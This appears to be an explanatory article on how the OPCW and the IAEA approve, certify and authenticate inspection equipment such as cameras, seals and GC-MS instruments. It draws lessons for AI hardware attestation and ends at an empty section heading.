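# How the OPCW and the IAEA approve and authenticate inspection equipment, and what this means for AI verification devices

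## Why both sides must trust an inspection device

States that sign arms control treaties often agree to let inspectors check their compliance. For chemical weapons, the inspectors come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. For nuclear material, they come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which checks that states do not divert uranium or plutonium from civilian plants to weapons and calls this work "safeguards". Both organisations depend on instruments such as chemical analysers, radiation detectors, seals and cameras. An instrument is useful only if the organisation that sends the inspectors (the inspectorate) trusts its readings and the state or plant operator that receives them (the host) allows it on the site. To meet these two conditions, the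 OPCW uses a list of equipment types that its member states approve, while the IAEA relies mainly on technical vetting by its own staff and on arrangements with each state. People who propose international agreements on artificial intelligence face the same problem with tools such as hardware attestation, in which a chip produces a signed statement of its identity and the software it is running.

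IAEA inspectors leave a surveillance camera in a plant to record whether anyone moves a container or opens a hatch while the inspectors are away. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives the purpose of surveillance as maintaining "continuity of knowledge". This means the inspectorate can account for an item for the whole time since it was last measured, and so has less need to measure it again. That works only if the pictures are genuine, but the host controls the building where the camera sits. An operator who wanted to remove material might feed the camera an old recording, swap its memory, or build a copy of its housing to hide a break-in.

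The host, by contrast, worries that a device outsiders have put in a sensitive building may record information the treaty does not cover, such as a trade secret or the guards' routine. The device may also contain an undisclosed transmitter.

Both worries came up in 2021 at Karaj in Iran, in a workshop that makes parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* (Masterson, 2022) reports that four IAEA cameras were recording there under a special arrangement in which Iran kept the recordings and would hand them over once the 2015 nuclear deal was back in force. On 23 June an apparent sabotage attack, which Iran blames on Israel, damaged the cameras, and Iran took them down. IAEA staff could not examine them until 4 September, when they found that one camera's data storage unit was missing. Iran's atomic energy organisation insisted that the sabotage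 had destroyed the records. *UN nuclear chief casts 'doubt' on missing Iran data* (Khera, 2021) quotes Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, as telling reporters "we have doubts about that". Iran suggested that a foreign power had hacked the cameras to carry out the attack. Grossi called this absurd and said that nobody could tamper with the cameras.

To resolve the dispute, the IAEA agreed to let Iran examine a camera. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), the agency would give Iranian security and judicial officials a sample camera and technical information to analyse on 19 December, with IAEA inspectors present, and would then install replacements at Karaj. Neither side had proved its suspicion by then. The IAEA wrote of a "sample camera", while the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, in Khera's report, spoke of one of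 the cameras due to be installed at Karaj. The difference matters because the host learns little about the installed camera from examining a sample unless somebody also checks that the two are alike.

### Five separate acts

*Type approval* settles once whether a kind of device, such as a camera model, may be used in a plant at all. The parties describe that kind of device by its function and specifications. An *item check* is an examination of the particular camera an inspector brings, usually on arrival, to see that it is of the approved kind.

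Neither act shows that the camera can still be trusted after half a year in the plant. The inspectorate therefore needs *equipment authentication* and *data authentication*. Equipment authentication is the inspectorate's own process of satisfying itself that the device is genuine, unaltered and working as intended. Data authentication is technical proof that a reading came from that device and that nobody has changed it since. The host needs *host certification*, its process of satisfying itself that the device is safe and reveals no more than the parties agreed.

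The last pair of terms comes from work on nuclear disarmament, where two states would inspect each other's weapons sites. *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (Brotz), a paper from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, reduces both processes to one test: whether the equipment has the functions that the parties agreed on and no others. The inspectorate worries about extra functions such as a hidden switch that makes the device report compliance. The host worries about hidden storage, or a sensor more sensitive than the task requires. The host's staff responsible for plant safety, physical security and information security must each be satisfied with the equipment.

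Brotz adds that equipment should be treated as belonging to whichever party last had sole control of it. An ordinary commercial instrument that the host bought and kept ready for the inspection is therefore host-provided, and the inspectorate should be as suspicious of it as of any other host-provided equipment. By the same rule, a camera that hangs unsealed in a plant for months in effect becomes the host's, whoever paid for it.

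### Two meanings of "authentication"

The two organisations use the word "authentication" in opposite senses. At the OPCW, the inspectorate has to persuade the host that the equipment is the approved item. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the host may inspect the team's equipment at the point of entry, with members of the team present, to check its identity. To make this possible, the OPCW's staff must attach "documents and devices to authenticate its designation and approval of the equipment". The host may exclude an item that lacks them or does not fit the description of the approved equipment.

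In the IAEA's glossary, authentication measures assure the agency that information is genuine and comes from a particular piece of equipment. The host is the party the agency has to guard against. Even in this sense, authentication can refer to a digital signature on a piece of data or to a physical inspection for signs of alteration, as Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008) note in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*. They use the word for the whole process of establishing that a system gives a true picture of the plant and that no adversary could manipulate the system.

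Sources also differ on who "certifies" a device. In Brotz, the host does, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention defines approved equipment as devices that the OPCW's own staff have certified.

A camera can pass one kind of authentication and fail the other. The host will accept a camera at the airport if it has the right papers and label, even if someone altered its software the week before. Inspectors may also be unable to use a camera because a document is missing, although the inspectorate can vouch for every picture it takes.

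The difference in emphasis probably reflects where the equipment is kept. OPCW instruments stay in the custody of the OPCW's staff and typically travel with the team, so the most sensitive point is when they cross the border, though the Annex also requires protection against unauthorised alteration. Many IAEA instruments stay on site after the inspectors leave. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) assumes an adversary with the resources of a state, who knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys, can probably obtain a copy to practise on, and can manufacture exact counterfeits of its enclosures. Such an adversary could easily forge a label and a certificate.

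### Who decides

At the OPCW, the member states approve the list of equipment types through the Conference of the States Parties, where each of them has one vote. The Conference normally meets once a year. According to the OPCW, it tries to decide matters of substance by consensus. If that fails, the chair defers the matter for 24 hours, after which a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough.

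The Executive Council is smaller than the Conference and meets more often. It has 41 member states (OPCW, *Executive Council*), which the Conference elects for two-year terms. The Council supervises the staff and approves the facility agreements that the staff negotiate with each state for individual sites.

Those staff are the Technical Secretariat, which is headed by a Director-General and includes the inspectors. Under the Annex, they draft and update the list, keep and calibrate the equipment, and approve the individual items. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Scientific Advisory Board consists of independent experts who give specialised advice on science and technology, and the Director-General appoints its members in consultation with the member states. The Board has no vote on any of the Secretariat's equipment work.

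The IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of member states, oversees safeguards. It can approve verification activities and act when a state breaks its safeguards agreement. Choosing instruments is the job of the secretariat, the agency's staff under its Director General, and in particular of its Department of Safeguards. The IAEA's glossary describes two internal steps. In *validation*, the agency confirms that an instrument meets its design requirements and works safely and securely. In *authorization*, which can only follow validation, it confirms that the results are good enough to use in verification. The glossary describes no role for the Board in either step.

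Each arrangement has a drawback. A state that objects to an OPCW instrument of an approved type is objecting to something its own representatives could debate and vote on, but an assembly of all the members must approve each new type. The IAEA's engineers can adopt a new camera without a vote, but the agency may then have to persuade states to accept it one at a time, as it did at Karaj.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

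Altering a digital picture leaves no scratch or broken seal, but cryptography can reveal the change, starting with a hash function. This function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, called a *hash*. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit almost certainly gives a different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

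Hashes alone are enough for checking software. Brotz describes comparing the program on a device with a "golden copy", a reference version that the parties already trust; if one bit differs, the comparison fails. But no golden copy exists for a picture that the camera has taken, and an operator who alters the picture can compute a new hash.

To solve this, the camera stores a private *key*, which is a secret number, and the inspectorate holds the matching public key, which need not be secret. The camera uses its private key to turn the hash into a *digital signature*, which anyone with the public key can check. For keys of realistic size, no known computer can work out the private key from the public one.

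In a toy version small enough to work out by hand, a record consists of four numbers: the camera's number (5), the hour (14), and the brightness of two patches of the picture (12 and 8). The hash function multiplies these by 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively, adds the results, and keeps the remainder after division by 33. The private key is 7 and the public key is 3, and both are used with the number 33.

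| Step | Calculation | Remainder after division by 33 |
|---|---|---|
| The camera computes the hash | 5 + 28 + 36 + 32 = 101 | 2 |
| The camera signs with the private key | 2⁷ = 128 | 29 (the signature) |
| The inspector applies the public key to the signature | 29³ = 24,389 | 2 |
| The inspector hashes the record as received | 5 + 28 + 36 + 32 = 101 | 2, so the signature is valid |
| The same check, after the operator has changed 12 to 30 | 5 + 28 + 90 + 32 = 155 | 23, so the inspector rejects the record |

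To hide the change, the operator would need to find a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 23. With only 33 candidates, this takes a minute (the answer is 23 itself). Real keys are hundreds of digits long to prevent such a search. The toy hash is just as weak, because changing the 12 to 23 leaves the hash at 2 and the old signature remains valid.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Tolk and Zendel list what data authentication should assure: that the data came from the designated sensor, that the sensor collected them in the right time window, and that nobody has modified them since. A valid signature proves only that something holding the private key signed exactly these data. The rest depends on physical facts about the camera: that the key never left it, that its clock was right, and that it signed the data before anyone could alter them.

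That last condition can be expensive. Tolk and colleagues describe a safeguards system with long cables between the sensors and the electronics that digitised their signals. A signature added at the electronics end would have authenticated any signal that came down the cable, including a false one. The builders had not enclosed the cables in tamper-indicating conduit (pipe that shows traces if someone opens it), so several hundred metres of it had to be installed in the finished plant, along with sealed junction boxes. Signing the data close to the sensor would have avoided much of this work.

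The signature also doesn't prove that the scene in front of the lens is the right one. If someone turns the camera towards the wrong container, or props a photograph in front of it, the camera will sign the misleading picture and the signature will be valid. Other sensors have the same weakness. The adversary Tolk and Zendel describe can bring in radiation sources or shielding to distort a measurement without tampering with the instrument. Inspectors need other evidence to detect such deception, such as a seal on the camera's mounting, a second sensor, or a visit.

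Signatures also do not protect against missing data. Even perfect signatures on the recordings from Karaj would not have helped with the storage unit that disappeared. If a camera numbers its records, the inspectorate can tell that some are missing, but not what they contained.

A signature does almost nothing to address the host's worry, because it does not limit what the camera records. A host that can read the signed file can at least see what is leaving the building. Often it cannot, because Tolk and colleagues require encryption, which makes data unreadable without a key, for everything the inspectorate does not intend to share. The agency has a good reason to withhold measurements, because an operator who saw them before declaring how much material the plant held could adjust the declaration to exploit the measurement errors. But the host then cannot read the data leaving its own plant,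 so it has to check beforehand what the device can record, by examining that device or one it has reason to think is identical.

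## The IAEA gains the right to bring its own instruments, 1957 to 1997

The IAEA can choose its cameras without a vote because of rights that states agreed to between 1957 and 1997. These rights let it measure, watch and seal nuclear material, and eventually look for traces of it in dust.

The agency's Statute, in force since July 1957, gave inspectors no general right to enter nuclear plants. According to the IAEA's 2001 glossary, the Statute lets the agency safeguard what it supplies itself, and otherwise act at the request of a state or of the parties to an arrangement between states. It therefore needs an agreement with each state. In the 1960s the agency drew up standard terms for these agreements, and the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the 1968 version. Inspectors could audit records and verify amounts of material,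 but could not operate a plant or direct its staff. The terms bound a state only as far as its own agreement incorporated them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliged its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. A committee open to every IAEA member worked out what the new safeguards agreements should contain. The IAEA published the committee's text as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), often cited as INFCIRC/153. According to the booklet's opening page, the Board of Governors asked the Director General to use the text as the basis for negotiations.

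### Instruments in the 1972 model agreement

The model agreement contains no list of approved instruments. Paragraph 6 obliges the agency to "take full account of technological developments in the field of safeguards". The agency is to follow the flow of nuclear material with instruments and other techniques at "strategic points" in a plant, "to the extent that present or future technology permits". Because of the word "future", a state that signed in 1975 accepted in principle that inspectors might later bring kinds of instrument that nobody had yet built.

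Paragraph 74 allows inspectors to examine records, make independent measurements of all the material under the agreement, check how measuring equipment works and is calibrated, and apply surveillance and containment (mostly cameras and seals). The last item allows "other objective methods which have been demonstrated to be technically feasible". The paragraph doesn't name anyone who has to accept the demonstration. In practice the secretariat decides. A state that disagrees can ask the Board to consider the question, and can take most disputes to a panel of three arbitrators whose decision binds both sides.

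Paragraph 75 is more restrictive. The agency may "arrange to use its own equipment for independent measurement and surveillance", but it may install that equipment only "if so agreed and specified in the Subsidiary Arrangements", a separate document that it negotiates with each state. Seals carry the same condition. Under the agreement itself, an inspector can bring a radiation detector into a store, measure the drums and take the detector away, but bolting it to the wall requires the state's written consent. Even for portable equipment, the word "arrange" implies some dealing with the state.

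If the Board adds a substance to the definition of nuclear material after an agreement enters into force, paragraph 112 makes the addition binding only once the state accepts it. The text does not require a state's consent to new measuring techniques. The difference looks deliberate, because a wider definition extends what a state must declare, whereas a better detector only improves the checking of what it already declares.

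### What each state still has to agree

Much of the bargaining over equipment takes place in the subsidiary arrangements. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Facilitating IAEA Verification Activities* (2014) describes their two layers. A General Part covers the whole state and needs no approval from the Board. Each plant also has a *facility attachment*, which covers matters such as the installation of cameras and seals, the number of routine inspections, and who pays for what.

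An attachment begins with the state's description of the plant's building and process. The agency uses this to choose the strategic points and a combination of surveillance and seals, and then negotiates the attachment with the state's nuclear authority, starting from a model text for that type of plant. The model agreement provides for re-examining the plant's design when safeguards technology develops, and the two sides can change the arrangements without amending the agreement. A new kind of installed camera may therefore mean revising one attachment, or dozens, each with a different government.

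A host can draw this out. Under the model agreement, both sides must "make every effort" to have the first subsidiary arrangements in force within 90 days, but there is no deadline for later changes. The agency has some leverage at the start. It may apply the agreement's procedures before the arrangements exist, and until the strategic points are settled, inspectors making their initial checks may go wherever the material appears to be. Once the points are settled, routine inspections are confined to them, which gives a host a good reason to finish the arrangements. The agency has much less leverage over installed cameras, because it cannot install one without the host's consent.

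The guide also describes many practical requirements. Most are reasonable in themselves, but a reluctant host could use any of them to stall without refusing the equipment. The operator assesses whether the equipment would compromise the plant's operation, safety or security. The equipment must meet local electrical codes, earthquake requirements and certification rules. It needs space, reliable power and, for remote monitoring, an internet connection. The agency typically has to contract with the responsible party at the plant to install a system, although agency technicians do the work inside the agency's cabinets and sensor housings.

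Customs can also delay an inspection. The agency's property is exempt from duty, but the guide warns that clearance may still hold up equipment. It recommends that states clear IAEA shipments without inspecting them, and it cites with approval one national authority that tells a plant's receiving department not to open the agency's containers. At the OPCW, by contrast, the host examines the equipment on arrival as part of the procedure.

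The agency also negotiates with the state over whether and how the data is sent to Vienna. If the state doesn't want plant data to leave electronically, inspectors carry it to Vienna on a memory device. If the data must not leave the plant at all, they review it on site during inspections. The camera is the same in each case, but without electronic transmission the agency may learn of a problem weeks later.

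A host can also block part of a camera's view after agreeing to it. At one plant described in the guide, someone brought a tool box into an area under surveillance. The box blocked part of the picture and was big enough to hold the nuclear items stored there, so the inventory had to be established again. Plastic sheeting around building work and lead blankets hung as radiation shielding can also block the view. The guide treats such cases as failures of communication, and most probably are, but inspectors could not tell from the pictures whether an operator had blocked the view carelessly or on purpose.

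If a host's obstruction becomes serious, engineers hand the matter to the governments on the agency's Board. The Board can call on a state to take action that is "essential and urgent" for verification, whether or not a dispute procedure is under way. It can also find that the agency is unable to verify that no material has gone to weapons, and report this to the agency's members and the United Nations. Both measures are severe for a disagreement over where to place a camera.

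### Seals and film cameras

An IAEA paper for the 1989 General Conference listed the surveillance devices then in use as optical devices and monitors of movement, radiation and power, along with human observers. The containment devices were "mainly seals".

The common metal seal is a small cap that closes over the ends of a wire, which the inspector has threaded through a lid or a door hasp. The seal shows whether someone has opened the container, but it doesn't stop them from doing so. The inspector later cuts it off and takes it back to Vienna, where staff compare marks inside the cap with an image made before the seal went out. They check that it is the seal the inspector attached and that nobody has opened it since. A photograph in the IAEA Bulletin (1994) shows this work at headquarters, done with the help of laser disk recordings.

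Film cameras were less self-contained. The camera sat in a sealed box at the plant and took pictures at intervals. Inspectors checked the seal, collected the film, had it developed, and looked through the frames for movements that did not match the operator's records. They could trust the pictures only as far as they trusted the box and its seal, because film has no signature. Digital signatures came into surveillance later.

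Hosts could easily accept these devices because a metal cap cannot hide a transmitter, and a film camera records roughly what a person standing in its place would see. The host's weak point was that it took no part in the comparison Vienna used to determine whether someone had opened a seal. Seals could also cost the operator money through no fault of its own. Seal failure is a common cause of anomalies, according to the guide, and can force the plant to take its whole inventory again. This is one good reason for the requirement that seals be agreed in advance.

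### The 1997 protocol brings in the Board

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear programme at sites they had no right to visit. The secretariat responded with a package of reforms called Programme 93+2. According to the IAEA, a report to the Board in March 1995 examined the cost of each proposed measure, the effort it required, the assurance it would give and its legal aspects.

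The most novel technique in the package was environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and laboratories search the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium. *The IAEA Environmental Sampling Programme* (Cooley, Kuhn and Donohue) reports that, after successful field trials, the Board approved the technique as a safeguards measure for use from 1996. Inspectors began with enrichment plants and with hot cells, the shielded rooms where workers handle highly radioactive material remotely. The IAEA did this under its existing legal authority, after consulting the national authorities on how it would be done. Paragraph 74 of the model agreement did not require a Board decision, so the secretariat apparently sought one for political support.

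The Board approved a method without choosing the cloth or the laboratory instrument that analyses it, so a better instrument would not have needed a new decision. This makes sense for sampling, because hosts worry about how much the dust can reveal, including work that ended years earlier, and that depends far more on the method than on the brand of equipment.

Other reforms needed new legal authority. In May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. It gives inspectors "complementary access" to places outside routine inspections, such as uranium mines, research sites and factories that make centrifuge parts. Article 6 lists what they may do there, which varies with the kind of place but includes visual observation, collecting environmental samples and using "radiation detection and measurement devices". Because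 that last phrase describes a category, it covers new models of detector without further approval.

For most locations, Article 6 of the 1997 text permits "other objective measures" outside the list only if they are technically proven and their use "has been agreed by the Board", following consultations with the state. The 1972 text had left open who judges a new method. The rule is different for locations that the agency picks itself, outside the categories a state has declared. Inspectors there start with environmental samples, and if these don't settle the question, they may look around and use radiation detectors. Any other measure needs the state's agreement, and the text doesn't mention the Board.

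Article 9 covers wide-area environmental sampling, the collection of air, water, soil or vegetation at a set of locations to look for undeclared activity across a region. The agency may not ask for access until the Board has approved the technique and the procedures for it, again following consultations with the state. This condition does not apply to sampling at a single location.

| What the agency wants to do | Whose agreement it needs | Provision |
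|---|---|---|
| Use a portable instrument during an inspection | Practical arrangements with the state | 1972 model, paragraph 75(d) |
| Install an instrument, or apply a seal | The state, in the subsidiary arrangements | 1972 model, paragraph 75(d) and (e) |
| Use a new radiation detector during complementary access | Nobody's, beyond the protocol itself | 1997 protocol, Article 6 |
| Use another kind of measure at most such locations | The Board, after consulting the state | 1997 protocol, Article 6(a) to (c) |
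| Use another kind of measure at a location the agency picked | The state | 1997 protocol, Article 6(d) |
| Sample a wide area | The Board, after consulting the state | 1997 protocol, Article 9 |

The line between a new device and a new measure isn't always clear. According to the IAEA's guide, inspectors on complementary access carry a laser range finder, a satellite positioning receiver and a voice recorder as well as a radiation detector. Article 6 mentions none of the first three. The natural reading is that they help inspectors observe and take notes, but a state could argue otherwise. Read literally, the two texts might also produce an odd result, in which a new technique needs the Board's agreement for complementary access but not for a routine inspection of the same plant.

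The protocol also strengthened the agency's right to transmit data. Article 14 obliges the state to permit and protect transmissions from IAEA devices to headquarters, including unattended ones, while taking account of commercially sensitive information. Either the state or the agency can insist on putting the details into the subsidiary arrangements. These provisions apply only to states that have brought the protocol into force. The NPT Briefing Book counted 144 such states at the end of 2025, and 12 others that had signed the protocol but not brought it into force, including Iran, which signed in 2003.

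### Secretariat judgement or state consent

The obvious argument for leaving decisions about instruments to the secretariat is speed. Cameras go out of production, and a vote on every replacement would add months to the testing and installation already required. Whether a detector measures plutonium accurately is also a question for physicists, and national delegations have little to add. The agency's engineers have practical experience that delegations lack, from designing the components of unattended systems to run for more than 150 months, on average, between failures.

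The strongest argument for consent is safety. The IAEA acknowledges in its guide that magnetic interference from its equipment might affect a reactor's safety systems, and the plant's staff know that reactor best. Outside certification can help. TÜV, a German technical inspection association, certifies that the agency's camera and unattended systems are safely designed and installed, but such a certificate cannot cover every cable in a particular building.

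Commercial secrets and sovereignty are harder to weigh, because a host that is hiding something will appeal to both. According to the IAEA, when the Board discussed the reforms, its chairman spoke of balancing the agency's need for information and access against the state's legitimate interests and constitutional obligations. The protocol's "managed access" provision is meant to strike this balance. A host can ask for arrangements that protect sensitive information, but they must still let the agency obtain credible assurance that nothing undeclared is going on. The 1972 text has a similar provision for factories, under which a state can ask for a special accounting area around a process step it wants to keep secret.

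The division of labour seems sensible for the instruments of the time. The secretariat judged whether a device measured properly, and the host had a say in what was installed in its facilities. But neither text gives the host a right to open an instrument or test what else it might record. In 2021, Iran had to negotiate to examine a sample camera. The omission hardly mattered for metal seals or film cameras, but a host cannot tell from the outside what a camera that runs software is storing.

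## The Chemical Weapons Convention puts equipment approval into the treaty, 1992 to 1997

Unlike the IAEA's agreements, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host test the inspectors' instruments. When inspectors arrive in the country, the host may examine the hardware and software of every item before any equipment goes to the site. In return, the host has much less say over which kinds of instrument the inspectors bring, because the member states agree on those in advance.

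Negotiators in Geneva had a full draft of the treaty by 10 August 1992, the date on the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992). The Convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997, according to SIPRI (1997), a peace research institute in Stockholm. In between, the OPCW Preparatory Commission, made up of 162 states, worked on details that the treaty had left open. According to its *Final Report* (1997), the Commission took every decision by consensus and had both an expert group on equipment and a specialist task force on inspection equipment. It opened a laboratory and equipment store in Rijswijk in September 1996, and eight months later the member states adopted a list of the equipment inspectors could take from the store.

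### Who prepares, approves, certifies and may refuse

Part I of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex defines "approved equipment" as the devices and instruments that inspectors need for their duties and that the Technical Secretariat has certified under its own regulations. The term can also cover administrative supplies and recording materials. The definition does not mention the Conference of the States Parties, whose role appears only in Part II.

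Paragraph 27 of Part II bars the host from restricting approved equipment that the Secretariat considers necessary for the inspection. When drawing up the list of approved equipment, the Secretariat must take account of safety at every type of plant where inspectors are likely to use it. The Conference considers and approves the list under Article VIII, paragraph 21(i). The OPCW Preparatory Commission linked that provision to the drafts it handed to the Conference's first session. The provision was therefore an obvious basis for approving a first list, but seems a less obvious one for approving later changes.

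Under paragraph 28, the Secretariat chooses the individual items and must, as far as possible, pick equipment designed for the specific kind of inspection. Paragraph 29 lets the host check the equipment at the border. If the team wants to use something already at the plant that doesn't belong to the Secretariat, such as the operator's own analyser, paragraph 30 requires the host to agree "to the extent it can". By the rule from Brotz described earlier, inspectors should trust such an instrument only as much as they would trust equipment supplied by the host.

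| Step | Who takes it | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Draft and update the list of types | Technical Secretariat | Part II, paragraph 27 |
| Approve the list | Conference | Part II, paragraph 27, with Article VIII, paragraph 21(i) |
| Certify equipment | Technical Secretariat | Part I, paragraph 1 |
| Calibrate and approve the individual item | Technical Secretariat | Part II, paragraph 28 |
| Decide what a given inspection needs | Technical Secretariat | Part II, paragraph 27 |
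| Check the item on entry and exit, and exclude it if it fails | Host | Part II, paragraph 29 |
| Approve the procedure for that check | Conference | Part II, paragraph 29 |

"Approved" therefore has two meanings. The annex defines approved equipment as equipment that the Secretariat has certified, whereas the OPCW's *Procedures for the Inspection of Equipment* (1997) define it as equipment from the list that the Conference approved. In practice an instrument needs both. The Conference approves a type of instrument, and delegates can do so without seeing the particular device that arrives at an airport. The Secretariat certifies that device, but its certificate is not enough if the type isn't on the list.

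Paragraph 29 lets the host exclude an item only if it does not fit its approved description or lacks the Secretariat's authentication documents and devices. It does not let the host exclude an item out of general suspicion or because the host believes the member states should never have approved the type. But the check has to establish that the item fits its description "to the satisfaction of the inspected State Party", so the host judges the match at the border.

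Approved equipment is also exempt from customs duties and inviolable, but the annex makes its inviolability subject to the Convention's other provisions, including the host's right to inspect the equipment. Without that qualification, the host could not handle the equipment at all, just as it cannot handle a diplomat's papers.

### The decisions of May 1997

The Conference first met from 6 to 23 May 1997. Eighty member states took part, according to the OPCW's *Report of the First Session of the Conference* (1997). On 14 May it adopted the procedure for checks at the point of entry (the airport or other place where a team arrives). Two days later it adopted two sets of rules, one on how inspectors may use their equipment and one on what happens to the equipment afterwards. The Preparatory Commission had already adopted all three texts at the eighth and tenth of its sixteen sessions.

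The list of equipment took longer, apparently because states found it harder to agree on which instruments to allow than on how to check them. The Conference adopted the list in a decision dated 23 May, the last day of the session. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported that debate about the list and a dispute over the Director-General's contract delayed the drafting of the OPCW's first budget.

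A corrigendum with the same date to the OPCW's *List of Approved Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (1997) deleted one item, personal chemical dosimeters, which measure how much of a chemical the wearer has been exposed to. Their entry in the technical specifications column had read "Specifications not approved yet". The deletion follows from the way the border check works, because a host compares each item with its approved description and the dosimeters had none.

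The OPCW's *List of New Inspection Equipment and Revised Specifications for Approved Inspection Equipment* (1998) describes the 1997 decision as a list with operational requirements, technical specifications and common evaluation criteria. A later edition, the OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010), explains changes since 1997 to the listed items but doesn't mark changes to the general requirements that apply to all equipment. Those general requirements are therefore certain only for 2010. Some version of the evaluation criteria already applied in 1997, but the wording and numbers may have been different.

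The list includes leather gloves and water bottles as well as technical devices. Most entries describe what a device must do, without naming a manufacturer. A satellite positioning receiver must fix its location to within one second of latitude and longitude (about 30 metres of latitude) and weigh no more than 4.5 kilograms. It must not be able to emit signals or connect to other equipment, and inspectors must be able to clear its memory when they leave. A calculator must handle most scientific functions but must not be programmable. The 2010 edition gives no reason for a change to either the receiver or the calculator entry, so both probably date from 1997.

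Planners of inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty modelled a draft equipment list on the OPCW's format (Sweeney, 2011, *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-19*).

### What every instrument must satisfy

The general requirements in the 2010 edition call for security against tampering "when applicable", with locks, seals or both. This is weaker than paragraph 28 of the annex, under which all designated and approved equipment "shall be specifically protected against unauthorized alteration". The requirements for the seals themselves are stricter. Repairing a broken seal well enough to escape detection must take more than 150 hours, and this must be independently verifiable.

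Much of the other evidence comes from the company selling the equipment. The supplier must provide a performance-validation report, which helps the Secretariat to certify the equipment, and the manufacturer must supply test results showing that it can survive transport and use. The Secretariat calibrates each item, but the general requirements do not oblige it to repeat the manufacturer's tests. This matters little for simple items such as water bottles, but when an instrument's software controls what inspectors see, a host or a rival state might reasonably ask who has examined the software apart from the company that wrote it.

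The environmental tests simulate a rough journey. Unless its entry specifies otherwise, packed equipment must still work after vibration equal to 400 kilometres in a military truck, a drop of 30 centimetres onto a hard surface, and the low pressure and cold of an airliner's climb to 11,700 metres. It must also withstand wind-driven rain and blowing sand. Most equipment has to operate between −25°C and 45°C. These tests matter for trust as well as durability, because a bad landing can knock an instrument out of adjustment and cause a false reading even if nobody has cheated.

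The requirements on information are more unusual. Analytical equipment must identify and record chemicals relevant to the purpose of the inspection while suppressing the display and recording of everything else. Its output must be convertible to a simple statement of whether scheduled chemicals (those on the Convention's control lists) are present. Where applicable, inspectors must also be able to remove parts that could retain chemicals or data from the site. The host must be able to verify the suppression features at the point of entry, rather than rely on the Secretariat's assurances. Where possible, these requirements also apply to other kinds of equipment.

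These requirements conflict to some degree. An instrument sensitive enough to find a trace of nerve agent can also find a trace of a secret catalyst. The OPCW asks for sensitive hardware rather than a cruder instrument that would protect the plant's secrets, and relies largely on software to withhold what inspectors have no right to know.

### An instrument that withholds most of what it finds

The clearest example is the *gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer* (GC-MS), a standard laboratory instrument that the OPCW requires in portable form. The gas chromatograph separates a mixture into its compounds. An operator injects a tiny amount of the sample, the instrument heats it into vapour, and a stream of gas carries the vapour through a long, thin tube called a column. Compounds move through the column at different speeds, so they come out one after another. The mass spectrometer then breaks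 the molecules of each compound into charged fragments with a beam of electrons and measures the fragments' masses. Software identifies the compound by comparing the resulting pattern, called a spectrum, with a library of known spectra.

A plant manager has good reason to worry about an unrestricted GC-MS with a large library of reference spectra. A sample from a reactor may contain the solvent, by-products and intermediate compounds of a process that a competitor would like to copy, and the instrument could identify many of them in an afternoon.

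Under the 2010 specifications, the instrument's library may contain only chemicals relevant to the Convention, and the operator must be able to narrow it further to suit the inspection. The hardware must be able to measure masses from 10 to 500 daltons (a hydrogen atom has a mass of about one), but software controls the sensitivity and how much of that range the team uses in a particular inspection. It must also be possible to convert the output to show only whether chemicals relevant to the inspection are present. The Secretariat certifies the programme for each type of inspection as part of the system.

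The OPCW calls the software that does this "dual-mode software for blinding", which suggests that it has an open mode as well as a restricted one. It works with AMDIS, a program that separates the overlapping signals of compounds that leave the column together, and with the OPCW's own database of reference spectra.

Suppose a wipe sample from a chemical works contains thirty compounds, including thiodiglycol, which is used to make mustard gas but also has industrial uses. An open analysis would show thirty peaks and a spectrum for each. In a blinded analysis, the instrument still measures all thirty compounds, but the software reports only thiodiglycol, the one that matches its library. If the sample contained no thiodiglycol, the inspectors would learn only that the software had found nothing relevant. Designers of *information barriers* for nuclear warheads face a harder version of this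 problem, because even the raw measurement is secret.

Because of this protection, inspectors cannot detect a chemical that is missing from the library, however strong its signal. A state that had developed a new agent might hope for this. False alarms are also harder to resolve. If a harmless compound has a spectrum close to that of a scheduled chemical, an analyst would normally rule it out by looking at the full data, but blinding hides those data. The host might then prefer to reveal more, since the alternative is an inspection report that mentions a suspicious chemical.

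Blinding the display would be of little use if the machine secretly kept a full record. The specifications therefore prohibit hidden data storage in hardware or software, and require a separate processor for data acquisition and a detachable hard disk for analysis. Any data that remain when the power is off must be able to stay at the site, in the joint custody of the Secretariat and the host. The software and hardware must also be easy to compare with the verified original.

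Specifications this detailed can end up being written to fit an existing product. The general requirements set the temperature limits for GC-MS instruments at 5 to 30°C, but the instrument's own entry sets them at 10 to 35°C. According to a footnote, the second range is the working temperature of the current model from Agilent, an instrument maker. The footnote is from the 2010 text, and the Council had changed the GC-MS entry in 2007 and 2008, so the details of the 1997 entry may well have been different.

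### A GC-MS passes through the airport

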